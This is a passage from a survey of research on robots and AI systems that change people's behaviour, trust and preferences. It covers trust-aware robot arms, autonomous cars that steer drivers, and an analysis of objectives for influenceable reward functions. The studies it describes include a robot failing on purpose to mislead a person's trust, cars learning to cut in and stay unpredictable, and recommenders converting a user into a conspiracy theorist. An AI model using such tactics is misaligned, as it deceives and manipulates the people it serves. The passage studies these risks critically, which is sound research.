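### Leading someone until they agree

A person may also come to choose the robot's plan because the robot has changed the situation. Mahmud, Li and Wang (2025), in *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty*, study a pair carrying an object through gaps between obstacles. The person judges each route by its length and its risk of collision, but perceives both differently from the robot. Instead of a constant adaptability, the person has a stubbornness that grows while the robot leads them the wrong way:

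stubbornness = initial stubbornness × exp(accumulated discomfort / η)

At each step, discomfort increases by the probability that the person prefers another route. A larger η means a more tolerant person. The robot leads until the person's stubbornness exceeds 1, and follows from then on. Suppose stubbornness starts at 0.5 and the robot estimates a 50% chance that the person prefers another route. Someone with η = 5 takes over after 7 steps, and someone with η = 15 after 21.

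In one simulated example, the robot headed for one gap while the person preferred another. A sensitive person took over early and went through their own gap. Two people who were more tolerant took over later, at steps 42 and 66, but by then the robot's gap was the better choice even by their own standards, so they went through it. Their attitudes to risk and distance had not changed, but an observer who saw only the end of the trip would think they had wanted the robot's route all along.

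Mahmud and colleagues count this as a success because the trip scored better on the robot's measure of distance and risk. They don't report whether it was better or worse by the person's own measure. The researchers got their values of η by showing twenty people pictures and videos of the routes and asking when they would stop following the robot. The comparisons were simulations, so they can't show how someone would react while holding one end of the load.

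### Trust as the hidden state

In the hallway, people's expectations of the robot affected whether they gave way. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) builds its model around one such expectation, trust in the robot's ability. A person and a robot arm clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Whenever the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or pick the object up themselves. Picking it up earns no points, while letting the robot continue may gain or lose some.

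The robot can't observe trust, which the model represents as a number from 1 to 7. After each object, trust changes according to a rule that depends on what has just happened:

next trust = a × current trust + b + random noise

The values of a and b differ for a success, a failure and an intervention, and for each kind of object. Trust determines s, the chance the person gives the robot of succeeding, and s determines whether they let it continue:

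P(let the robot continue) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[s × points for success + (1 − s) × points for failure]))

This is the softmax choice model with two options, one worth zero. The table uses Chen and colleagues' points and the simplifying assumption that the person gives the robot the same chance with every object.

| Object | Points for success | Points for failure | Lets robot continue if s = 60% | Lets robot continue if s = 90% |
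|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 65% | 71% |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 | 40% | 80% |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 14% | 86% |

A person's trust in the robot has little effect on whether they let it take the bottles, but a large effect on whether they let it take the glass. A robot that plans only one move ahead reaches for the glass first, because it is worth the most, and the person usually stops it. The trust-based planner starts with the bottles, where the person has little to lose by letting it try, and reaches for the glass after several successes have raised their trust.

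Chen and colleagues learned the rules from 222 people who rated their trust after each object. Adding trust raised the model's log-likelihood only from −156.4 to −153.4, a small gain given the extra parameters. In an online experiment with 201 participants, however, people whose robot used the trust-based planner stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass than people whose robot ignored trust. In a laboratory experiment with a real arm and 20 participants, the reductions were 100% and 71%. Teams with the trust-based planner earned significantly more points in both experiments.

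Average trust over the whole task did not differ significantly between the groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes raise trust more than later ones, so people who let the other robot take the glass at the start gained a lot of trust at once. The planner did better because people trusted it enough by the time it reached for the glass. A robot that always took easy objects first would probably have done about as well, because the arm never failed in these experiments and everyone saw the same successes. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for building trust before risky actions than for tracking trust as a hidden state.

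All participants knew the points and had the same aim throughout. The robot changed their beliefs about its ability, which changed whether they stepped in.

The planner can also lower trust. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time and can fail on purpose with other objects. It tries the can first, to find out how much the person trusts it. If they let it continue, it deliberately fails with the bottles to make them more likely to step in when it reaches for the glass. This robot averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one that tried to maximize trust. The person is rightly wary about the glass, but only because the robot has misled them about the bottles. Chen and colleagues assume that people won't expect deliberate deception. Someone who realized the failures were staged might well lose a different kind of trust, which a single number for ability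 doesn't measure.

Later planners use trust in other ways. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020) also tracks what each partner believes about the other's intentions and capabilities, and reports that correcting those beliefs improved teamwork and trust. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) uses trust to plan for a robot whose human supervisor may take over when trust is low.

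### Noticing that a partner has changed goals

The robots described so far try to get their partners to adopt a plan. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) instead consider a partner who changes goals for their own reasons without announcing it. In one example, a mason laying bricks goes indoors to install drywall when it starts to rain, and it is too noisy there to tell the robot.

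A single push on the table reveals which plan a person is following, but recipes share many steps, so a cook's change of plan may not show for some time. Ghose and colleagues give their robot a list of possible recipes and a large collection of step sequences for making them. The robot keeps several sets of the person's past actions, each containing actions that might all belong to the current recipe. After each new action, it adds that action to every set and checks whether any known sequence contains all the actions in the set. If no set fits any recipe, it concludes that the goal has changed.

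The robot then has to decide which earlier actions still matter. Suppose the person fetched berries for a smoothie and switched on the blender, but then put yogurt into a glass. No recipe contains all three actions. The robot ranks the earlier actions by how common they are across recipes and drops the least common first. Fewer recipes use a blender than berries, so it drops the blender. Berries and a glass of yogurt fit a parfait, and the robot can start helping with that. The bounded-memory model would drop the berries after a few steps simply because they were old, whereas this method keeps an old action for as long as it fits a recipe with the newer ones.

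The robot also tries to make the new goal obvious sooner by leaving the person to take a *differentiating action*, one that helps with only a few of the remaining goals. If the person could be making a smoothie or a parfait, the robot fetches the yogurt, which is useful for both. That leaves the person to get the blender, which is useful only for the smoothie, or the oats, which are useful only for the parfait. The robot looks three steps ahead and chooses actions that are useful for as many plausible goals as possible. This works partly because the partners take turns, can't wait and can't repeat an action. In a real kitchen, the person might watch the robot for a while instead of acting.

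The robot can be late to detect a change. Someone who decides while fetching berries to make a parfait instead of a smoothie gives no sign of it until they do something that doesn't fit a smoothie. The robot could also mistake an improvised step that is missing from its collection for a change of goal.

Ghose and colleagues tested the method in simulation with 30 recipes, which give 870 ordered pairs of first and second goals. One kind of simulated cook never changed goals, another changed once at a random point, and a third also made mistakes on 10% of steps. The main baseline was Recursive Bayesian, an earlier method that allows for changing goals but relies on a short history and isn't designed to draw out informative actions. Two other baselines, Critical Decision Points and Information Gain Maximization, are designed to draw out such actions but assume a fixed goal.

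When cooks changed goals, the new method identified the new recipe sooner than the baselines, stopped making wrong guesses earlier and guessed correctly more often. It added few steps to tasks that took 28.7 steps on average. When the goal was fixed, the new method and Recursive Bayesian both made their last wrong guess about halfway through, earlier than the two methods designed for fixed goals. These results depend on cooks following the recipes. The only test with a physical robot was a demonstration in which a researcher switched from making a smoothie to making a parfait. The new method recognized the change quickly, while Recursive Bayesian struggled until the final step.

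In this model, the simulated cook switches goals at random, whatever the robot has done. The robot influences only which action the cook takes next, and so how soon the robot finds out about the switch. In Nikolaidis and colleagues' model, by contrast, a clash with the robot leads a person to switch.

A robot in a kitchen could also easily prompt a person to change goals. In the demonstration, the robot had already fetched yogurt and a glass when the researcher switched to the parfait, which uses both. The researcher had planned that switch, but another cook might think of a parfait because the ingredients were now on the counter. With this method, the robot would detect the new goal and help with it, but would have no way to learn that its own help had prompted the change. To learn that, it would need to estimate how the chance of a switch depends on what it has just done.

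## Drivers and partners who adapt over many encounters

People who had refused to follow the robot HERB's plan for the table expected it to give way again when they met it in a hallway. Drivers who repeatedly meet the same autonomous car could similarly learn to predict it, and a car that relied on their first reactions would then plan badly. Experiments with repeated encounters have found that drivers change their reactions, but they provide much less evidence that drivers start to want something different.

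### Planning around a driver's reaction

An autonomous car that treats other drivers as moving obstacles predicts where they will go and stays out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, argued that this makes the car defensive and hard for others to read. Other drivers respond to whatever the car does, so they let the car plan with that response in mind:

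car's plan = the u_R that maximizes R_R(x, u_R, u_H*)

driver's response u_H* = the u_H that maximizes R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

Here x is the current state of the road, u_R and u_H are the steering and acceleration of the car and the driver, and R_R and R_H are their rewards. Researchers learn the driver's reward beforehand from people's driving or their answers to comparisons (Sadigh, 2020, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*). Game theorists call this kind of interaction a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves and a follower responds. Treating the car as the leader makes the problem easier to solve, although on a real road the car and the driver affect each other.

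Suppose a woman is driving on a motorway near an autonomous car that aims to slow her down. She scores one point for each unit of progress and loses 100 for a collision. The car loses one point for each unit of her progress and 10 for a collision.

| Car | Driver | Her progress | Chance of a collision | Her expected score | Car's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | Drives on | 10 | 0% | 10 | −10 |
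| Merges ahead of her | Yields | 6 | 0% | 6 | −6 |
| Merges ahead of her | Passes | 9 | 10% | −1 | −10 |

If the car merges, her best response is to yield. The car therefore expects −6 from merging and −10 from staying where it is, so it merges.

Sadigh and colleagues' car found several such manoeuvres without anyone programming them. It merged in front of a driver to slow them down, blocked two lanes to get them to move to a third, and backed up slightly at a junction to get them to go first. A user study suggested that the car could change drivers' behaviour as planned. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) acknowledges that a car optimizing its own reward in this way can implicitly "manipulate" a human driver's actions. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that game-theoretic planning is making cars more aggressive, and proposes a formal way to include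 courtesy in their plans.

*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version in which the car can estimate a driver's style or attention on the road. For example, it can inch forward at a junction and observe how the driver reacts. If it infers that a driver is distracted, it doesn't merge in front of them.

The car can therefore revise its estimate of a driver, but it still assumes that a given driver responds to the same merge in the same way each time. In the example, the woman yields because passing carries a 10% chance of a collision, and she would do better to pass only if that chance were below 3%. After meeting the car a dozen times, she may have learned to move over early enough to reduce it to 1%. She would then expect 8 points from passing and 6 from yielding. The car would wrongly predict that she yields, even though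 her reward function had not changed.

### Learning a strategy from the last encounter

In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020), Xie, Losey and colleagues designed a robot that expects its partner to change between encounters. In their example, a driver slows down the first time an autonomous car brakes in front of her. Because the car had no apparent reason to brake, she drives around it the next time.

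Their method, called LILI, describes the partner by a latent strategy z, a short list of numbers that stays constant during an encounter and may change before the next one. Nobody tells the robot what the partner's strategy was. It learns from its own record of each encounter, which contains the states it observed, the actions it took and the rewards it received:

1. A neural network called the encoder converts the record of one encounter into eight numbers, the predicted strategy for the next encounter.
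2. A second network, the decoder, uses those numbers to predict the states and rewards that the robot will experience in the next encounter.
3. Training adjusts both networks to make the robot's recorded experience as probable as possible. The numbers are useful only if they capture whatever the partner is about to do that affects the robot.
4. The robot learns a policy, a rule that chooses each action based on the current state and the predicted strategy.

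The robot learns its policy by reinforcement learning, and it tries to maximize reward across encounters:

total = sum over encounters i of γ^i × (robot's reward in encounter i)

where γ is a number below 1 that gives later encounters less weight. This formula contains no term for influence. But the robot's behaviour today affects the partner's strategy tomorrow, and some strategies are better for the robot than others. A robot that maximizes the total will therefore accept a worse result today if it leads to a more convenient partner.

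In one simulation, a robot chases a hidden target on a circle. The target moves 0.2 radians clockwise after each encounter the robot finishes inside the circle, and 0.2 radians counterclockwise after each one it finishes outside. A version of LILI that considered only the current encounter learned to reach the target accurately wherever it was. The full version learned to stop short of the target or overshoot it, to keep the target moving back and forth near the robot's starting point. It earned more reward because the robot had less far to travel.

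Xie and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to block shots at air hockey. Its opponent, another robot, always aimed away from the place of the last block. An arm that moved at random blocked 18% of shots. One trained by ordinary reinforcement learning learned to defend only one side, so it blocked 44%, while one trained with LILI blocked 91%. The researchers gave the arm a bonus for blocks on the left. With LILI, the opponent shot left 41% of the time, compared with about a third when the arm ignored its influence on later shots. The maximum possible was half, because the opponent never aimed at the same place twice in a row.

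The only person in these experiments was an expert player, who also aimed away from the last block. Pandemic restrictions prevented a larger study. LILI stopped 29 of this player's 40 shots, and the ordinary learner stopped 18. But Xie and colleagues used the version of LILI that doesn't try to influence later shots, because the full version had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed too often against a human's less accurate shots. The experiments show that a robot can learn to steer an opponent that follows a simple, consistent rule, but they don't test whether it can steer a person.

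### Partners who follow different rules

People react to a robot in different ways. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022) gives an example in which a person and a robot arm each add a block to a tower, and the robot earns reward for matching the person's choice. If the robot keeps picking green, a competitive person may switch to orange, a collaborative one may also pick green, and another may ignore the robot. The same person can also switch from one of these reactions to another.

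Their method, RILI, therefore estimates two hidden things, the current strategy z and the rule p by which the person changes it:

z(i+1) = F(p, z(i), record of encounter i)

The robot infers the strategy in each encounter from the record of that encounter, and infers p from the sequence of recent strategies. The network that computes F then predicts the next strategy and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The policy uses both, so when the prediction is uncertain, the robot can choose something that suits several possibilities, such as the block the person has picked most often. The robot keeps training all the networks as it works with people.

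Parekh and Losey also adapt a mathematical guarantee from supervised learning to estimate how well the robot will do with new people. If costs are on a scale from 0 to 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected cost with new people ≤ average cost so far + √[(D + ln(2√N / δ)) / 2N]

N is the number of different rules the robot has encountered, and D measures how far its learned estimates have moved from their starting point. With δ at 5%, the last term would be 0.36 after 20 rules and 0.06 after 1,000, even if D were zero. So the guarantee is weak until the robot has encountered a great many kinds of partner, and it applies only if new partners come from the same population as the old ones.

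RILI learned from scratch to catch people in a virtual game of tag. In the tower task, it trained first with simulated partners and then adapted to each participant over 30 encounters. Parekh and Losey report that RILI tended to earn higher rewards than earlier methods in both studies. This doesn't prove that it influenced people, because a robot can also earn higher rewards by predicting them better.

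Training by trial and error exposes people to a robot's early mistakes. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead used a fixed set of recordings of a cooking game. Their method learned a set of latent strategies from these recordings, and how to steer a partner between them. The recordings can't contain anyone's reaction to the finished robot, so its designer still has to test whether people respond as predicted.

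### Drivers who stop yielding

Sagheb and colleagues tested what happens to a car's influence when people meet it repeatedly. Their definition of influence is narrower than "any change the robot causes". It compares a new robot policy with the one the robot started with, and counts the new policy as influential if

- the robot's expected total reward is higher than before, and
- the person behaves differently from how they behaved before.

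Sagheb and colleagues explain influence as a change in the person that raises the robot's reward. It is possible only if each one's reward depends on what the other does. A car that makes someone drive more aggressively hasn't influenced her if the change only lowers the car's reward. The definition also doesn't depend on whether she is better or worse off. The formal conditions don't require the change in the person to cause the increase in the robot's reward, so a car that finds a faster route and also happens to startle a driver would meet them.

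In their first study, the car planned with the Stackelberg method described above. Its reward was

car's reward = −(driver's speed) − 10 × (1 if there is a collision, 0 otherwise)

The car's reward formula contained no safe speed, although Sagheb and colleagues describe the aim as keeping drivers to one. The reward was higher the slower the person drove, and would have been highest if the person had driven backwards. Participants scored points for making progress, so the car was in effect their opponent.

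Each participant met the car 36 times, with 12 encounters each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The 45 online participants watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or try to pass. The other 10 drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals.

On the highway and at the intersection, online participants passed the car significantly more often in their last encounter than in their first (p < 0.001). The change was not significant at the roundabout (p = 0.25), where people rarely yielded even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had right of way. The simulator drivers got significantly further along the road in their last encounter than in their first in all three settings. The car therefore lost some of its influence within a dozen encounters of each kind. Sagheb and colleagues also cite work by Cooper and colleagues (2019), in which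 robots quickly lost their influence in a simple repeated driving task.

Greater driving skill doesn't easily explain the result, because the simulator drivers had already practised on roads without an autonomous car until they consistently reached expert scores. They may still have become better at driving around other cars in general. A comparison group that met a car which wasn't programmed to slow them down would have helped to separate this improvement from learning about the car's tactics.

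### Modelling how reactions change

Sagheb and colleagues argue that earlier robots lose influence because they assume a person's way of reacting is fixed. Their unified framework describes the person with two hidden quantities. The first, z, is the strategy the person is following now, such as driving defensively. The second, φ, is the rule that governs how they react, such as "slow down if the car merges". At each step or encounter t:

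person's action: a_H(t) = π(s(t), z(t))

short-term change: z(t+1) = g_S(s(t), a_R(t), a_H(t), z(t), φ(t))

long-term change: φ(t+1) = g_L(s(t), a_R(t), a_H(t), φ(t))

Here s is the visible state, such as the positions of both cars, a_R is the robot's action, and π is the robot's model of how the person acts. The short-term equation describes the change in a driver who becomes defensive when a car merges. The long-term equation describes a change in the rule she acts by, such as when she has seen so many merges that she now speeds up to block the next one.

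The robot combines s, the driver's strategy z and the driver's rule φ into one augmented state, x = (s, z, φ), and plans how its actions will change all three. It controls its own movements directly but can affect z and φ only indirectly. Because it can see s but not z or φ, the problem is a mixed-observability Markov decision process (MOMDP). The robot chooses actions that maximize its expected total reward under its probability distribution over z and φ.

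The woman on the motorway shows why the long-term equation matters. Suppose she yields when the car merges, unless it has merged in more than three of their last six encounters, in which case she passes. Sagheb and colleagues gave one of their simulated drivers a similar rule. Her progress is 10 when the car stays in its lane, 6 when she yields and 9 when she passes.

| Car's plan | Her total progress over 12 encounters | Over 100 encounters |
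|---|---|---|
| Never merge | 120 | 1,000 |
| Always merge | 96 | 888 |
| Merge every other time | 96 | 800 |
| Merge four times, hold back three times, repeat | 88 | 768 |

A robot car that always merges slows a driver down four times, and from then on she passes it. A car that models her rule for when to yield can hold back often enough that she always yields when it does merge. Under this plan, the car holds back in three of every seven encounters and slows her down more overall than the car that always merges.

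Earlier methods are simplified versions of the framework. It reduces to the Stackelberg method when z is the robot's planned actions, the person is assumed to see them, and φ is left out. Nothing is then hidden, so the MOMDP becomes an ordinary MDP in which the person chooses the best response to the robot's plan.

Methods such as LILI are a special case in which z is hidden but φ is constant. The robot also replaces its probability distribution with a single best guess and assumes that it will learn the hidden state at the next step whatever it does, so it has no reason to act to find out more about the person. The bounded-memory adaptation model that HERB used similarly keeps a person's willingness to switch constant.

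Sagheb and colleagues put RILI in the same group, although it does allow the person's rule to change. RILI treats a change of strategy as a reaction to the robot, but it treats a change of rule as happening independently of the robot, perhaps because a new person has arrived. In the unified framework, the robot's behaviour can cause both. RILI can detect that a driver no longer yields and learn her new rule, but it can't predict that one more merge will make her stop yielding.

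The full problem is hard to solve because the number of possible beliefs grows quickly with the number of hidden quantities, and each extra person adds another z and φ. Sagheb and colleagues tested only one robot with one person at a time. A real car would encounter thousands of drivers and usually couldn't identify those it had encountered before. A driver who had learned to handle one car could also use the same tactics on every other car with the same software.

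### Tests with simulated and real people

In the first simulation, a driver met an autonomous car 100 times on a highway. The driver normally responded to the car's move, but moved first if the car had merged in more than three of the past six encounters, and went back to responding after a crash. With the unified method, the driver made less progress, the two cars collided less often and the autonomous car earned more reward than with the Stackelberg method (p < 0.001 for each). The unified planner was built on the correct assumption that the driver would either move first or respond.

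In a second set of simulations, Sagheb and colleagues compared the unified method with Parekh and Losey's. They simulated 50 people for 100 encounters in each of three tasks: trapping someone who moves around a circle, passing a driver who changes lanes, and reaching for the same object as a partner. In all three, the robot achieved its aim significantly more often with the unified method. When the simulated people changed their rules, the older method had to relearn their behaviour.

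The researchers then tested a simplified version of the framework on 11 people who walked back and forth across a room to collect blocks while a drone crossed their path. Here z was the person's reward function and φ was the person's belief about the drone's reward. The drone maximized

reward for crossing quickly without a collision + λ × (person's uncertainty about the drone's reward at the next step)

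A larger λ gives more weight to keeping the person guessing. Her uncertainty is 1 bit if she thinks the drone is equally likely to be bold or cautious, and 0.47 bits if she is 90% sure that it is cautious. In practice, the drone switched at random between backing off only when someone was very close and backing off when they were further away. By contrast, Habibian and colleagues' robot chose questions to reveal what it had learned.

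Each person had 25 encounters with this drone and 25 with a Stackelberg drone, which always backed off at the same distance. The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time reversing (p < 0.001). Sagheb and colleagues take this to mean that it got people to yield more often, but reversing time also depends on the drone's own rule for when to back off. People seemed to insist on going first more often as they got used to the Stackelberg drone, but the increase in its reversing time between the first eight encounters and the last eight was not significant (p = 0.09). The drone study therefore doesn't confirm the decline found in the driving study.

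In the last study, 20 people drove in the simulator with three versions of the autonomous car. One used the Stackelberg method, one added random noise to that method's actions, and one used the unified method. Each person met each version 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection, for a total of 180 encounters. The reward was the same as in the first study, so the car again earned more reward by slowing people down.

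| Measure | Unified method compared with the other two |
|---|---|
| Driver's progress | Lower in both settings |
| Collisions on the highway | About the same as with added noise |
| Collisions at the intersection | Lower than with either |
| How predictable drivers found the car | Less predictable than either |
| How much drivers felt they changed their driving | More than with either |

Drivers still got around the car with added noise, which suggests that being erratic isn't enough to prevent this. They also found that car easier to predict than the unified one.

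The evidence that the unified car's influence *lasted* is weaker. The main statistical tests compare averages across encounters and don't test how each car's influence changed from the first encounter to the last. To show that the influence lasted, Sagheb and colleagues give example drives from the start and end, in which only the unified car still slowed the driver or crossed first. The tests also appear to count each of the 600 encounters (30 for each of 20 people) as a separate data point. Encounters with the same person are not independent, so the published p-values may overstate the certainty.

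"Long-term" also has a limited meaning here, because each encounter in the last study started as soon as the previous one ended. A commuter who meets a car once a day for two months would have about as many encounters, but with time in between to forget the car, complain about it or discuss it with other drivers.

### An objective, a strategy or a prediction

The unified framework doesn't require z or φ to represent anything in particular. Sagheb and colleagues say that in earlier methods the hidden variable could be a person's willingness to adapt, their strategy, or their reward or preferences. The equations are the same in each case, and only the designer's interpretation differs. In the tests, the hidden variables had these meanings:

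| Test | What z represents | What determines the next z |
|---|---|---|
| Air hockey | Where the striker aims | A fixed rule to aim away from the last block |
| Building towers | Which block the person picks | Whether the person competes, collaborates or ignores the robot |
| Simulated lane changes | Which lane the driver moves into | The driver's rule for choosing a lane |
| Crossing paths with a drone | The person's reward function | The person's belief about the drone's reward |

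In the first three studies, z is a strategy, which can change while the person's goal stays the same. A striker who aims left and then right wants to score both times. Only the drone study defines z as an objective, as Basu and colleagues did with a driver's moods. But the drone tried to keep the person uncertain about the drone's reward, so it was trying to influence the person's beliefs rather than their objective.

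Methods such as LILI make the interpretation harder still, because the encoder learns whatever numbers best predict the robot's own experience. If a change in a driver's objective and a change in her belief about the car lead to the same behaviour, training doesn't require the encoder to represent them differently. For example, the woman on the motorway would start to pass the car if she still put the chance of a collision at 10% but cared more than 3.3 times as much about progress as before. If the car recorded only whether she yields, its data would look the same as if she had learned to pass safely.

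A change in strategy or belief explains the decline in yielding more easily than a change in preference does. Participants knew from the start that they scored points for progress, and they got better at scoring them with experience. If the car had made people *want* to drive more slowly, they should have kept yielding. But the studies are a poor test of preferences, because the points gave people a reason to keep the same objective however they felt about the car.

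Sagheb and colleagues worry that cars which repeatedly merge in front of people could make them more aggressive drivers. To test this, an experimenter could have people drive without points, both on an empty road and among unfamiliar cars, before and after 30 encounters with a car that cuts in. People who had only learned to handle that car should drive much as they did before. If people instead drove faster in both settings, and still did so a week later, that would be better evidence that the car had changed what they wanted, especially if people who had spent the same time with a courteous car did not speed up.

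## What a robot should maximize when it can change the objective

If a car that keeps cutting in made a cautious driver want to drive fast, a robot serving her could follow her old preference or her new one, but not both. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight objectives for a machine whose actions can change what a person wants. They find that each one either rewards the machine for influence the person may not want or makes it so cautious that it often does nothing.

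### Two reward functions in one person

Their framework, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), has the states s and actions a of an ordinary MDP, together with:

- Θ, the cognitive states the person can be in
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability of the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state, given the current ones and the action
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a reward function for each cognitive state θ

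A person's cognitive state includes anything internal that affects how they rate an action, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief generally shouldn't count as a change of reward. But they doubt that anyone will fully separate preferences from the beliefs, moods and biases that existing reward-learning methods also pick up. An apparent change of reward function in a DR-MDP may therefore be only a change of belief.

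Each reward function can rate any action, including one the robot takes while the person is in a different cognitive state. A calm commuter, for example, can have a view on how her car should drive when she is impatient.

In the main example, a machine can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob normally rates doing nothing at 10 and conspiracy theories at −100. If the machine shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing more at 100 and seeing none at −100. If the machine stops, he returns to normal. Over ten steps, the totals depend on which Bob does the rating:

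| What the machine does | Rated by normal Bob | Rated by conspiracy-theorist Bob | Rated by Bob as he is at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never shows conspiracy theories | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Always shows them | −1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |

Normal Bob wants the machine never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, but if he does become one, he will want it always to show them. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* when no policy is optimal according to every reward function the person could come to have, as in Bob's case.

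The last column of the table uses the real-time reward objective, which scores each step by what the person wants at that step. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks in effect do the same, because people click on what they want at the time. Over H steps, always showing Bob conspiracy theories earns −100 once and 100 at each later step:

always: −100 + 100 × (H − 1)

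never: 10 × H

With two steps, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist earns a total of 0 and leaving him alone earns 20, so the machine leaves him alone. With three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so the machine changes him, as it does for any longer horizon. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for deterministic settings with two reward functions, where a person can change from the first to the second but not back. If the person's long-run average reward can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a machine that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

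A defender of real-time reward could say that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist if the numbers are right. This assumes that a point is worth the same to both Bobs, which philosophers and economists dispute. Normal Bob might also object that −100 is too small a penalty for a change that could last for years. But if he can raise the penalty until it prevents the change, conspiracy-theorist Bob can raise his reward too, and the numbers would never settle.

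Adding θ to the state of the world, as Tian and colleagues did with a person's internal model, doesn't help either. The designer still has to decide which θ to use to rate each step, and choosing the current one results in real-time reward again.

### Serving the person as they were

Scoring every step by the person's initial reward function seems safer, because the machine can't raise its score by making them easier to please. This works if Bob isn't a conspiracy theorist at the start. If he already is one when the machine learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and to draw him back in if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences every few months wouldn't necessarily fix it, because he would keep asking for the same thing.

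Sometimes people want a machine to hold them to an earlier preference. In another of the paper's examples, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Initial reward favours refusing the burger and real-time reward favours ordering it, but neither objective accounts for why she changed her mind.

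Maximizing a person's initial reward function can also push them away from their starting preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would make him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to, and should according to his initial reward function. Once he is a poet, he hates it and rates each step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

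A cooking game shows both kinds of failure in a robot. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, and earns the player 25 points. The player also enjoys the deliveries themselves, valuing each onion delivered at θ and each plate at 1 − θ. People come to like what they do, so each onion delivered moves θ halfway towards 1 and each plate moves it halfway towards 0.

Suppose the player starts at θ = 0 and likes only plates. A soup gives at most 1 point of enjoyment to someone who likes only plates and at most 3 to someone who likes only onions. A robot that maximizes real-time reward therefore has an incentive to block the plates until the player gives up and delivers onions, which raises θ to 0.875 after three onions. A robot that maximizes initial reward has an incentive to keep the player from ever delivering an onion, even when that would speed up the soup. Carroll and colleagues worked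 this out on paper and did not test it with players.

### Eight objectives

In a DR-MDP, a robot influences a person's reward only if the person goes through a different sequence of reward functions than they would have if the robot had done nothing. This definition is narrower than "any change the robot causes", and several of the eight objectives depend on it.

| Objective | How it scores the machine | What it permits | Where it fails |
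|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the person's reward function at that step | Influence whose later gains outweigh its early losses | Often rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Every step by the reward function the person ends up with | Almost any influence that the person approves of afterwards | Ignores all earlier objections, so even one step is enough to justify converting Bob |
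| Initial reward | Every step by the reward function the person starts with | Whatever the person would have approved of at the start | Locks people in, or makes them miserable for the sake of an old ambition |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the reward functions the person would probably have had without the machine | Adapting to changes that would have happened anyway | Gives up on helping people improve on those changes, and can still push them elsewhere |
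| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but only for policies that leave the natural course of the person's rewards unchanged | Help that has no effect on what the person wants | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Myopic reward | Only the current step, by the current reward function | Whatever pleases the person now | Still rewards influence that pays off at once, and makes the machine less capable |
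| Privileged reward | Every step by one reward function that the designer considers correct | Influence that this reward function favours | Someone has to choose it, and the machine may still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | By every reward function the person could have, compared with inaction | Influence that none of them rates as worse than inaction | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

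The UD in ParetoUD stands for unambiguous desirability. Write EU_θ(π) for the total reward that policy π is expected to earn according to R_θ. The policy must satisfy

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ

and no other policy that meets this condition may be at least as good for every θ and better for some.

The next table shows what the robot would do under each objective in three examples, with Bob starting out normal. In the third example, clickbait gets more engagement than news at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations.

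| Objective | Show Bob conspiracy theories? | Push the reluctant poet? | Show clickbait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Yes | No | Only at the last step |
| Final | Yes | Yes, until the last step | No |
| Initial | No | Yes | Yes |
| Natural shifts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Constrained real-time | No | No | No |
| Myopic | No | Yes | Until the user is disillusioned |
| Privileged | Depends on the chosen reward | Depends on the chosen reward | Depends on the chosen reward |
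| ParetoUD | No | No | No |

Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid all three bad outcomes, but only by choosing the default each time. That is less attractive when the influence might be good. For example, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is lying on the sofa. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised, she rates nudges at 100, even for times when she is tired. These are the same numbers as Bob's, so under both objectives the trainer doesn't nudge her. Many people would want the machine to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. No rule based only on the numbers can do both, because the two cases are mathematically identical.

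ParetoUD can also permit a bad outcome. In another example, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. He rates his situation at −1. A machine can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three units and drinks two. Drinking two units scores higher than drinking one under all of Charlie's possible reward functions, so ParetoUD permits this policy. But the anxious Charlie rates his situation at −5. Carroll and colleagues say that ParetoUD guarantees no harm to any "self", but Charlie ends up feeling worse than if the machine had done nothing. They list the result as hard to judge.

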